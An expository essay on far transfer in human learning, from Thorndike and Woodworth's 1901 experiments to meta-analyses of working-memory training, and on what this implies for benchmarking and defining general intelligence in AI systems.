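# Far transfer in human learning and the measurement of generality in AI systems

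## What transfer of learning is, and why claims about AI generality depend on it

Transfer of learning is a change in performance on one task that results from having learned another. Psychologists have studied it since the end of the nineteenth century, largely because schools rely on it. Teachers set invented sums in the hope that pupils will one day check real bills. Examinations also rely on transfer. When someone passes a hard medical examination, employers and patients assume that this person can do much that the examination didn't test, and the assumption is usually sound enough to act on. People now make the same inference about artificial intelligence (AI) when they see a system score well on a set of difficult questions and conclude that it understands medicine or can reason in general.

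Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the system came to do well. Its training data may have included the same questions, close copies of them, or thousands of others of the same type. Or the system may have learned something from quite different material that also works here. All of these histories can produce the same score, but they support very different expectations about how the system will do on the next unfamiliar task. Psychologists first encountered this problem when studying how people learn.

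### Near and far transfer

The source task is the one someone has learned, and the target task is the one on which an experimenter looks for an effect of that learning. In *Teaching Transfer*, Perkins and Salomon (1988) give the example of a person who has only driven cars, rents a small truck to move house, and finds it manageable. This is near transfer, because the target task, driving the truck, is much like the source task, driving a car. Far transfer is to a task in a different domain or setting. Their example is the line in Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 about summer's lease having too short a date, which draws on knowledge of landlords and contracts in a poem about the seasons. Transfer can also be negative, as when a driver used to a manual gearbox tries to press a clutch in an automatic car.

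Near and far transfer are the two ends of a scale that has no agreed unit of measurement. Perkins and Salomon accept that even the border between transfer and ordinary learning is fuzzy, since moving from one make of automatic car to another involves hardly any gap. This vagueness has contributed to disagreement among researchers. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a literature in which some researchers find transfer almost impossible to demonstrate, others find it everywhere, and a few would abandon the concept. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute much of the disagreement to researchers who didn't specify how their two tasks differed, and so compared results that were not comparable.

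### The doctrine of formal discipline

For most of the nineteenth century, educators took far transfer for granted. According to the doctrine of formal discipline, the mind consists of faculties such as memory, attention and reasoning, and exercising a faculty on any material strengthens it for all material. On this view, Latin and geometry were worth studying even for pupils who would never use either.

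The best-known American defence of this view is the Yale Report of 1828, which the faculty of Yale College wrote after the college's governing body asked in 1827 whether to drop the "dead languages" from the curriculum. The faculty argued that education has two aims, "the discipline and the furniture of the mind", meaning expanding its powers and stocking it with knowledge, and that discipline was perhaps the more important. They compared the mind to a body in training. Because one repeated motion does not develop the whole body, they doubted that languages alone, or mathematics alone, could develop the whole mind. This position was more careful than the one critics later attacked, but the faculty offered no measurements to support it, and none were available at the time.

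### What Thorndike and Woodworth found

The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) measured transfer in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, using a design that most later transfer studies have copied in some form. They tested people on a target task, trained them on a source task until they had clearly improved, and then tested them on the target task again.

Many of the source tasks were estimation exercises. For example, a subject judged the area of paper rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. The target tasks changed the shape, the size or both. Two subjects, W. and T., went through several versions. The table gives each subject's total error after training as a percentage of the error before, so 100 means no change and a higher figure means the subject got worse.

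| Source task | Target task | W.: source | W.: target | T.: source | T.: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of rectangles | Areas of triangles | 38 | 230 | 39 | 43 |
| Areas of rectangles and triangles | Irregular shapes of similar size | 38 | 98 | 34 | 34 |
| Weights of 40–120 grams | Everyday objects of similar weight | 51 | 38 | 59 | 87 |
| Lines of 0.5–1.5 inches | Lines of 6–12 inches | 22 | 147 | 25 | 100 |

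Both subjects improved greatly on everything they practised, but the improvement carried over erratically to other tasks. After practising on short lines, T. was no better on longer ones and W. was worse. On irregular shapes, T. kept all of the benefit and W. kept almost none, although their training was similar. Another four people trained on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres. Their benefit generally shrank as the test areas grew larger than those in the training, although the very largest areas did not fit this pattern.

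These results do not clearly show an absence of transfer, though later accounts have often reported them that way. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a history of the research, reports no transfer from rectangles to triangles. But T.'s error on triangles fell by more than half. W.'s figure of 230 per cent is partly due to a low starting error. Before training, W.'s average error on triangles was 0.11 square inches, already smaller than W.'s error on the practised rectangles after training. This left little room to improve, and even a small increase in error would be large as a percentage. The samples were also tiny, and Thorndike and Woodworth said they were looking for general tendencies, not exact amounts.

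Thorndike and Woodworth's results count against a general faculty of estimation. If training had strengthened such a faculty, the benefit should have appeared widely and fairly evenly, because everyone followed the same plan. Thorndike and Woodworth looked for more ordinary causes. One subject, N., had to judge areas in square centimetres knowing only how many centimetres make an inch. On four small areas, her average error was 22.7 square centimetres. After she looked at sample areas of known size for two minutes, it was 8.8. Twenty-eight rounds of training then reduced it only to 6.0. Most of her gain came from learning what a square centimetre looks like, which is knowledge that applies to any task in those units.

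In a second set of experiments, five people practised marking every word containing both *e* and *s* in printed text. Before and after this practice, they took tests on other letter pairs, misspellings and scattered capital *A*s. Accuracy improved most on the pairs *s–p* and *e–r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who had no training in between. The second time, these people took 86 to 95 per cent of their original time but missed more words. Taking a test is practice for taking it again, and without an untrained group, researchers cannot separate the gain in speed from retaking a test from the effect of training. Thorndike and Woodworth reported no such group for the estimation experiments, so even the transfer they found there may be overstated.

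### Common elements

This work led to the common-elements account, which holds that learning transfers to the extent that two tasks share parts. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* quotes Thorndike's summary from a later textbook: "Addition improves multiplication because multiplication is largely addition." On this view, Latin helps with French because many of the facts are the same, but it should do little for geometry.

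An experiment with an adding machine shows how useful the idea can be. Norcross (1920), in *Experiments on the Transfer of Training*, had six people practise entering four-digit numbers with one hand over several weeks. The practised hand came to need about 33 per cent less time, and the idle hand about 28 per cent less. Skill seemed to have crossed from one side of the body to the other. But Norcross had six more people sit beside an operator and read the numbers along without touching the machine, and they improved by about 23 per cent with the right hand and 27 per cent with the left. Much of what had seemed to pass between the hands was probably practice in reading numbers, which helps whichever hand does the typing. (Some of it may also have come from the preliminary test, which everyone took with both hands.)

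The obvious difficulty is defining an element. In 1908 the American psychologist Charles Judd reported an experiment in which schoolboys threw darts at an underwater target, which refraction made appear displaced. Judd had explained refraction to half of them. According to *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, the explanation made no significant difference at first, but the instructed boys did considerably better when the depth of the water changed. Judd concluded that learning transfers through general principles rather than identical elements. A defender of Thorndike can answer that the principle is itself an element the two tasks share. But if anything can count as an element, the theory can explain any successful transfer afterwards without being able to predict when transfer will fail.

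Perkins and Salomon accommodate both results by distinguishing two mechanisms. In low-road transfer, a situation that looks familiar triggers a well-practised routine, as the truck's steering wheel does. High-road transfer requires someone to deliberately abstract a principle and see that it applies elsewhere. It can link much less similar situations, but it takes effort and often does not happen. The common-elements account remains useful mainly as a check on claims of transfer. Before crediting a general ability, one should list what the two tasks share, and for a person that list is often short enough to write down.

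### How a language model learns, and what it has already seen

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is. It writes by adding one word or fragment after another. Its behaviour depends on adjustable values, often many billions of them, and training means adjusting these values.

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's numerical values to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. In fine-tuning, developers continue with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a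 grader scores its attempts, and the procedure makes outputs like those that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. After training, the values normally stay fixed, and what a user types affects only the current task.

Much of the usefulness of language models depends on transfer from the first stage of training. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) observes that these models learn both from solutions to the task of interest and from modelling unrelated, unlabelled text. Its mathematical results leave out learning from unrelated text and cover only new cases drawn from the same source as the training examples.

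Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have a thousand questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. Benchmarks resemble examinations, but an examiner of people knows roughly what the candidates have studied, because there is a syllabus and their time is limited. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would read fewer than 900 million words in twenty years. The training text of a large model can run to trillions of words, so the model may have processed more than a thousand times as much, on nearly every subject that people write about.

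Outsiders cannot easily check what a model was trained on. Developers often keep the composition of their training data private, and even when the data are open, a search for the exact wording of a test question will miss a translation, a paraphrase, or the same problem with different names and numbers. Once a benchmark is public, its items spread to forums, tutorials and other datasets, and the later stages of training may include exercises that developers wrote with that sort of test in mind. The presence of test items or their equivalents in the training data is called contamination. Because of it, a tester often cannot say what the source task was, and so cannot judge whether the transfer is near or far.

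The analogy has a second weakness. An examination for people can be short because human abilities occur in familiar combinations. A candidate who can work out a difficult dosage, for example, can almost certainly read a chart and hold a conversation. Examiners have learned this from long experience with people, but for a new kind of system someone has to establish which abilities occur together.

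### Measuring the size of an effect

Transfer is a matter of degree, and studies measure performance in different units, such as seconds, errors, attempts or percentages. To compare results across studies, researchers use an effect size, usually written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

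*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) reproduces figures from an experiment by Edmonds and colleagues in which people had to discover solutions by trial in an environment with a hidden causal structure. Participants with no earlier experience of such a structure needed 20.66 attempts on average (standard deviation 9.09), while those with experience from a related environment needed 13.85 (standard deviation 10.00). Dividing the difference of 6.81 attempts by the combined standard deviation of about 9.56 gives an effect size of *d* = 0.71. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so this is a substantial effect. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the average experienced participant did better than about three-quarters of the inexperienced ones.

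The value of *d* depends on the spread as much as on the difference. If the participants had varied twice as much, the same saving of 6.81 attempts would have given a *d* of only 0.36. This matters when comparing people with machines. Human studies normally use the spread between individuals, while a study of a model might use the spread between repeated runs of one system or between different systems, and each choice gives a different *d* for the same improvement.

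### The decisions a tester faces

Testing an AI system for generality, or judging a claim based on such a test, first requires a definition of generality. The word may mean competence in many domains, quick learning of new tasks, or abilities that rise and fall together, and evidence for one of these may not be evidence for another. Comparing the system with people also requires knowing how far people transfer what they learn. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many training studies, suggest that people do not routinely apply their learning to very different tasks, and anyone who assumes they do may be too quick to fault a machine for failing to do so.

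The tester must also choose how far the test should be from what the system has learned, and in what respects, and check whether the training data already contain it. A tester who controls the training can run a direct experiment like those of 1901, training a system in one domain, testing it in another, and comparing it with a system that had other training or none. Testing a claim about quick learning means measuring how much experience the system needs before it can do something new. If the claim is that certain abilities go together, the evidence is the pattern of scores across many benchmarks and models. Finally, the tester must decide what they can predict from the result about tasks that nobody has tried yet.

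## Stating which kind of generality is being claimed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers who use the term measure different things, however, so whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of breadth, a profile of human abilities or efficiency of learning, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the details are open to dispute.

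### Competence in many domains

The broadest claim of generality covers every task that a computer could pose. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this definition into a formula. The agent and its environment take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins them by guessing how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are heavily biased, a capable agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

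The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit description about one in a million. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

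A specialist scores low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would earn a very high V at chess. But chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue would earn little in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program gains at least some reward in a huge number of environments.

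K is not computable, so a test can only approximate the formula. The weights are also a choice. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Different weights can reverse the ranking of two agents. For example, someone who weighted environments by their usefulness to people might rank a system that only predicts protein shapes above a simple program that learns a little about everything.

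Later definitions restrict the tasks to ones that people do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Its levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level, which they class as either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most, and so classed them as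 "Emerging AGI".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use graded levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to treating generality as binary and proposed five levels. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master, so their scheme can be used to state a claim of generality but not yet to test it.

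Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did specify the tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if it has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They took the abilities they test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built over a century by analysing how people's scores on many different tests correlate. They derived ten domains from the model, each worth 10 points out of 100, and scored two of OpenAI's language models on them.

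| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project web page kept by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the figures describe systems from 2023 and 2025, not current ones. A total score can also hide large differences between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, which fits the fact that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

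*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes reporting a system's profile across ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and ideally with unpublished questions. They next give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median person in even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations.

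Many of the abilities described in *Measuring progress toward AGI* had no good tests when Burnell and Kelly published it in March 2026. They announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps.

These schemes use different human baselines. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues with a cross-section of people who finished school. The choice matters because a system that translates poorly between Finnish and Korean would outperform nearly everyone in a cross-section but hardly anyone who knows both languages.

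The claim must also specify which system it covers. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools and its harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and access to tools. They accept that the same model can therefore appear more or less intelligent depending on its harness.

Someone who claims that a system is competent in many domains should list the domains, name a comparison group and set a pass mark. The evidence is a separate score for each domain, and how the developers trained the system is irrelevant to this claim. A tester can refute the claim by finding a listed domain in which the system fails, but success supports it only for the domains on the list.

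### Learning new tasks quickly

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it is a mistake to ignore a system's training, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough examples. He describes a program that stores situations with the right response to each and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. If developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for a video game, this program can eventually play well, but its ability to deal with anything unlike its examples never improves.

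OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet explains that people are impressed when a machine plays chess well because, in humans, such skill is evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that apply to many other tasks. A chess program, however, may have acquired its skill by a method that works only for chess.

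For this reason Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His full formula uses the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, but he also gives a schematic version for a single task:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that one could not get from the simplest solution to the training examples. If a system can pass the test by doing exactly what worked in training, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start, and experience is the amount of relevant new information it receives while learning. The overall measure combines these quantities and averages the result over a stated range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks one values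 more. A system scores highly if it reaches a good level of skill on tasks that differ from its training, with few priors and little experience.

Like K, these quantities cannot be computed, and Chollet accepts that nobody can fully quantify a system's prior knowledge in practice. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers have seen before, and he designed the ARC tests for this purpose. This recommendation is hard to follow with language models, because pretraining may have supplied much of the solution to almost any task people have written about.

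*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI, illustrates the difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, so a test confined to them would favour her, but only Beth can easily drive somewhere new. To support a claim of quick learning, a tester has to record how much experience each system needed to reach a fixed level on a new task, and compare systems that started from similar positions.

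### Abilities that rise and fall together

Psychologists who work with intelligence tests often use "general" in another sense, based on correlations between tests. When many people take many tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, so all the correlations are positive. This pattern is called the positive manifold, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for most of it. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. If researchers gave people a range of sports tests, such as sprinting, swimming and basketball throws, they should expect positive correlations and could calculate a general factor of fitness. That factor would not imply that a very fit person could cope on the surface of Venus.

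A general factor describes differences within a group, so one system's scores can't reveal it. It also doesn't show how capable the group is. Suppose five systems take ten tests, and the first scores 5 per cent on every test, the second 10 per cent, and so on up to 25 per cent. Scores on any two tests correlate perfectly, yet every system does badly on all ten. Five systems that all score 95 per cent on every test are broadly competent, but their scores don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated.

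If the claim is true of a group of systems, one can estimate a system's scores on some tests from its scores on others. The evidence for it comes from the results of many systems on many tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing. Hendrycks and colleagues took a list of abilities from that literature, but their total score does not show whether those abilities vary together among machines as they do among people.

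### Whether any mind is general

Some researchers would drop the word. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human intelligence, which is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's report, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general" and argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

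Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out the sceptical case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is poor at chess by the standard of computers. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. An example from Chollet supports their case. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write.

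Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that, whatever people could do in theory, their limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This seems right. Hassabis's argument relies on the brain approximating a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. An ordinary laptop also approximates one, so the argument can't explain what makes a brain more general than a laptop.

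However, the no free lunch theorem supports the sceptics less than it appears to, because it gives every conceivable problem equal weight. As Chollet points out, the tasks that matter in this universe are far from an even sample of those problems. Among the tasks that matter, some systems can plainly do more than others. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of Deep Blue, which could play only chess, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, whose underlying methods also worked for chess and Atari video games. People have learned to build aircraft and submarines, although none of their distant ancestors needed to. Neither people nor these programs are universal, but generality can come in degrees without having a maximum.

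Most of the disagreement is resolved once the person claiming generality states a range of tasks. The rest is about what to measure, and on this the sceptics are close to Chollet. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" and judge a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks. They object to definitions based on what a system can already do, partly because the list of things to test would never end.

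### Two systems with the same scores

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, both score 80 per cent in each of ten domains. A's developers trained it on all ten, and B's developers trained it on three.

If the claim is competence in many domains, A and B are equal. A buyer who needs work done only in those ten domains is right to treat them as equal.

If the claim is about quick learning, A and B may differ widely. Suppose both are tested in one of the seven domains that B's developers left out, and that knowledge built into each system supplies 10 per cent of a good solution. A got the other 90 per cent from training in that domain. B got 30 per cent from training in the other three domains, and nobody supplied the remaining 60 per cent. If both systems have a skill of 0.8 and, for simplicity, the same generalisation difficulty of 0.5, Chollet's schematic ratio is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4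 for A and 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0 for B. His full measure would widen the gap, because the test resembles A's training more than B's.

B's advantage depends on how little its three domains share with the other seven. If the three were algebra, programming and English, and most problems in the other seven could be reduced to those, B's training might also have supplied 90 per cent of the solution, and the two ratios would be equal. A tester can't answer this old question of common elements by counting domains.

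If the claim is that abilities rise and fall together, the scores of A and B are no evidence either way, since there are only two systems and their scores don't differ. A tester would need many versions of each. Suppose developers built twenty versions of B with different amounts of training in the three domains, and scores in all ten domains rose and fell together. This would suggest that the ten domains draw on something in common. But twenty versions of A could produce the same pattern simply because developers with more money train more heavily in every domain. To tell these explanations apart, the amount of training in each domain would have to vary independently.

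Most people would reasonably expect B to do better in an eleventh domain unlike the other ten, but they could not base that expectation on the two sets of scores.

### What a human test measures in a machine

The example assumed that 80 per cent means the same for A as for B. If a test was designed for people, it is doubtful that a score means the same for a machine as for a person. Chollet notes that psychologists validate an intelligence test by showing that its scores predict things people value, such as success at school. That evidence comes from people, and it does not automatically apply to anything else that can take the test.

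A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same level of the ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. A mathematics test in difficult English lacks this property across native speakers and recent immigrants, because an immigrant may know just as much mathematics and still score lower. A test given to both people and machines may lack it too, and can easily overstate the machine's ability. For example, repeating a list of digits is a classic test of working memory because a person has to hold the digits in mind. A language model usually has the whole list in its input while it answers, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of what else it can keep track of.

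Researchers check for invariance between groups of people by matching members of each group on overall ability and seeing whether any question is still harder for one group. They also check that each question is equally closely related to the ability in both groups, and that the score predicts the same things. If people who score 80 on a reasoning test solve 70 per cent of the new problems they meet at work, and models that score 80 solve 40 per cent, then the same score predicts different performance for people and models. Morris and colleagues would consider using psychological tests, but only after someone has checked that the tests are suitable for computers, since many may not measure the same thing in computers as in people.

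*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related question, whether models respond to psychological experiments as people do. Wu and colleagues converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about topics such as objects, causes, other people's thoughts and blame. For each experiment, they calculated R², the square of the correlation between the average human response and the average model response. An R² of 1 means there is a perfect linear relation between the human and model averages, and 0 means there is none.

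The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. Wu and colleagues also compared one half of the human participants with the other and, after correcting for the smaller samples, obtained 0.92 to 0.95. This standard is demanding because both halves took part in the same study. In a fairer comparison, 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments. Their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, against 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap is smaller but still substantial. Larger models came closer to people, but progress was much slower than on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

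A poor match with human answers doesn't necessarily mean poor ability. Many of the experiments involve judgements that have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, and a model might also differ from people by being more accurate. Wu and colleagues could test this second possibility in the 11 experiments that reported accuracy. People averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Gemini's answers were more like people's in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This evidence is limited to 11 experiments and one model, but it doesn't support the idea that models differ from people because they are better at the tasks.

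CogGym gives reasons not to assume measurement invariance between people and models, although it does not test for it, which would require first matching them on some ability. The same questions produce different patterns of response in people and in models, and the match varies widely even among experiments on a single topic. Gemini's responses matched people's almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes within the same paper. A label such as "causal reasoning" may therefore group tasks that belong together for people but not for models.

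Those who favour human tests can reply that it doesn't matter if a system makes unusual errors or reaches its answers in a strange way, provided that it does the work. Burnell and colleagues state that the faculties they list describe what a system can accomplish, and that they are agnostic about how it does so. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that an AGI need not think or understand as a person does.

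The reply is convincing when the test is the work itself, as when a system built to translate contracts is tested on translating contracts. But tasks such as repeating digits or completing number series are useful only as proxies for something broader, and what psychologists know about how well they serve as proxies comes from studies of people. Burnell and colleagues recommend varied formats and unpublished questions, which reduce the risk that a system has learned little beyond the test but cannot establish what its score predicts. Chollet wants benchmark designers to measure how success on a benchmark relates to success on a range of real tasks, and a claim about machines requires those measurements to come from machines. Burnell and colleagues do not regard cognitive tests as a substitute for trying a system on the actual work before deploying it.

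## Setting the human standard: how far people's learning carries

Most adults can do many different things, but they learned most of them separately. Over the past two decades, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether getting better at one thing makes a person better at others. Most of these test whether a few weeks of demanding mental exercise can improve thinking in general. How far people carry their learning from one domain to another matters to anyone who expects a "human-level" machine to do the same.

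### Working-memory training

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while doing something with it, as in mental arithmetic. People with a large working memory tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on specific knowledge. If a better working memory causes better reasoning, training it should make people reason better.

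In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training on a memory task improved people's reasoning. The task was the dual n-back, in which a person follows two streams of items at once, such as the positions of a square and spoken letters, and responds whenever an item matches the one n steps earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of K, R, K is a match. The program makes the task harder as the person improves. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes four groups that trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days at about 25 minutes a day, so even the longest course took about eight hours. Comparison groups took the same tests but did no training. Afterwards the trained participants did better at remembering digits and at a reasoning test they had not practised, and longer training brought larger gains. Training explained about 7 per cent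 of the variation in reasoning scores.

This looked like far transfer, and other researchers tried to repeat it. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) reports an experiment in which one group of young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, a second did 20 sessions of an object-tracking task that trains attention, and a third did no training. Both trained groups improved greatly at their own task and kept the improvement for at least six months. Neither improved on any other test, including tests of reasoning, reading and other measures of working memory. In *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016) gave 57 people aged 30 to 60 five weeks of either n-back or processing-speed training and also found no gain in reasoning.

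An experiment with 57 people can easily miss a modest effect, so failures like these don't rule one out. But small samples also make positive results less trustworthy. With 20 people in each group, which is typical of this research, a difference is statistically significant by the usual threshold only if it is at least about 0.64 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.1, a study of that size could report a significant gain only by overestimating the effect more than sixfold. Journals prefer significant results, so they will tend to publish the overestimates. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that detecting an effect of 0.3 reliably would take about 175 people per group, and almost no study in the field has had that many.

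Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications containing 145 comparisons of trained groups with groups that had no training or a different kind of training. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports that the average gain in adults' nonverbal reasoning was 0.20 when the comparison group had done nothing and 0.10 when it had done some other activity. For n-back training alone, the figures were 0.26 and 0.15.

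Even the 0.10 may be too high. The five studies with the largest effects each had fewer than 20 people per group and used only one test of reasoning. In four of them, the comparison group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. If trainees gain two points and the comparison group loses three, the calculated benefit is five points, three of which come from the comparison group's decline. Nobody has a good explanation for why healthy adults would become worse at reasoning over a few weeks, so chance probably produced much of the apparent benefit.

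### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

Sala and colleagues combined the results of multiple meta-analyses. For each study, they subtracted the comparison group's gain from the trained group's and divided the difference by the spread of scores before training. They averaged these effect sizes within each meta-analysis, giving more weight to more precise studies, and then averaged the results across meta-analyses. In total, they used 332 samples with 21,968 participants.

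They built three models. Model 1 covers near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks in children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. Model 2 covers far transfer from the same training to abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed. Model 3 adds far transfer from video games, music lessons, chess lessons and "exergames", which combine mental games with physical exercise.

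They ran each model on all the studies, then again on only those with an active control group, one that did another engaging, mentally demanding activity. They also corrected for publication bias, mainly by plotting each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and fitting a line. If small, imprecise studies report bigger effects than large ones, the line slopes, and its value at a standard error of zero estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.

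| | All studies | All studies, corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: memory training, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Model 2: memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Model 3: all programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after both adjustments, but it is small and varies with age. In the studies with active controls, the corrected effect was 0.49 for typically developing children and 0.14 for adults. Far transfer nearly disappears, and it varies across programmes and age groups no more than would be expected by chance.

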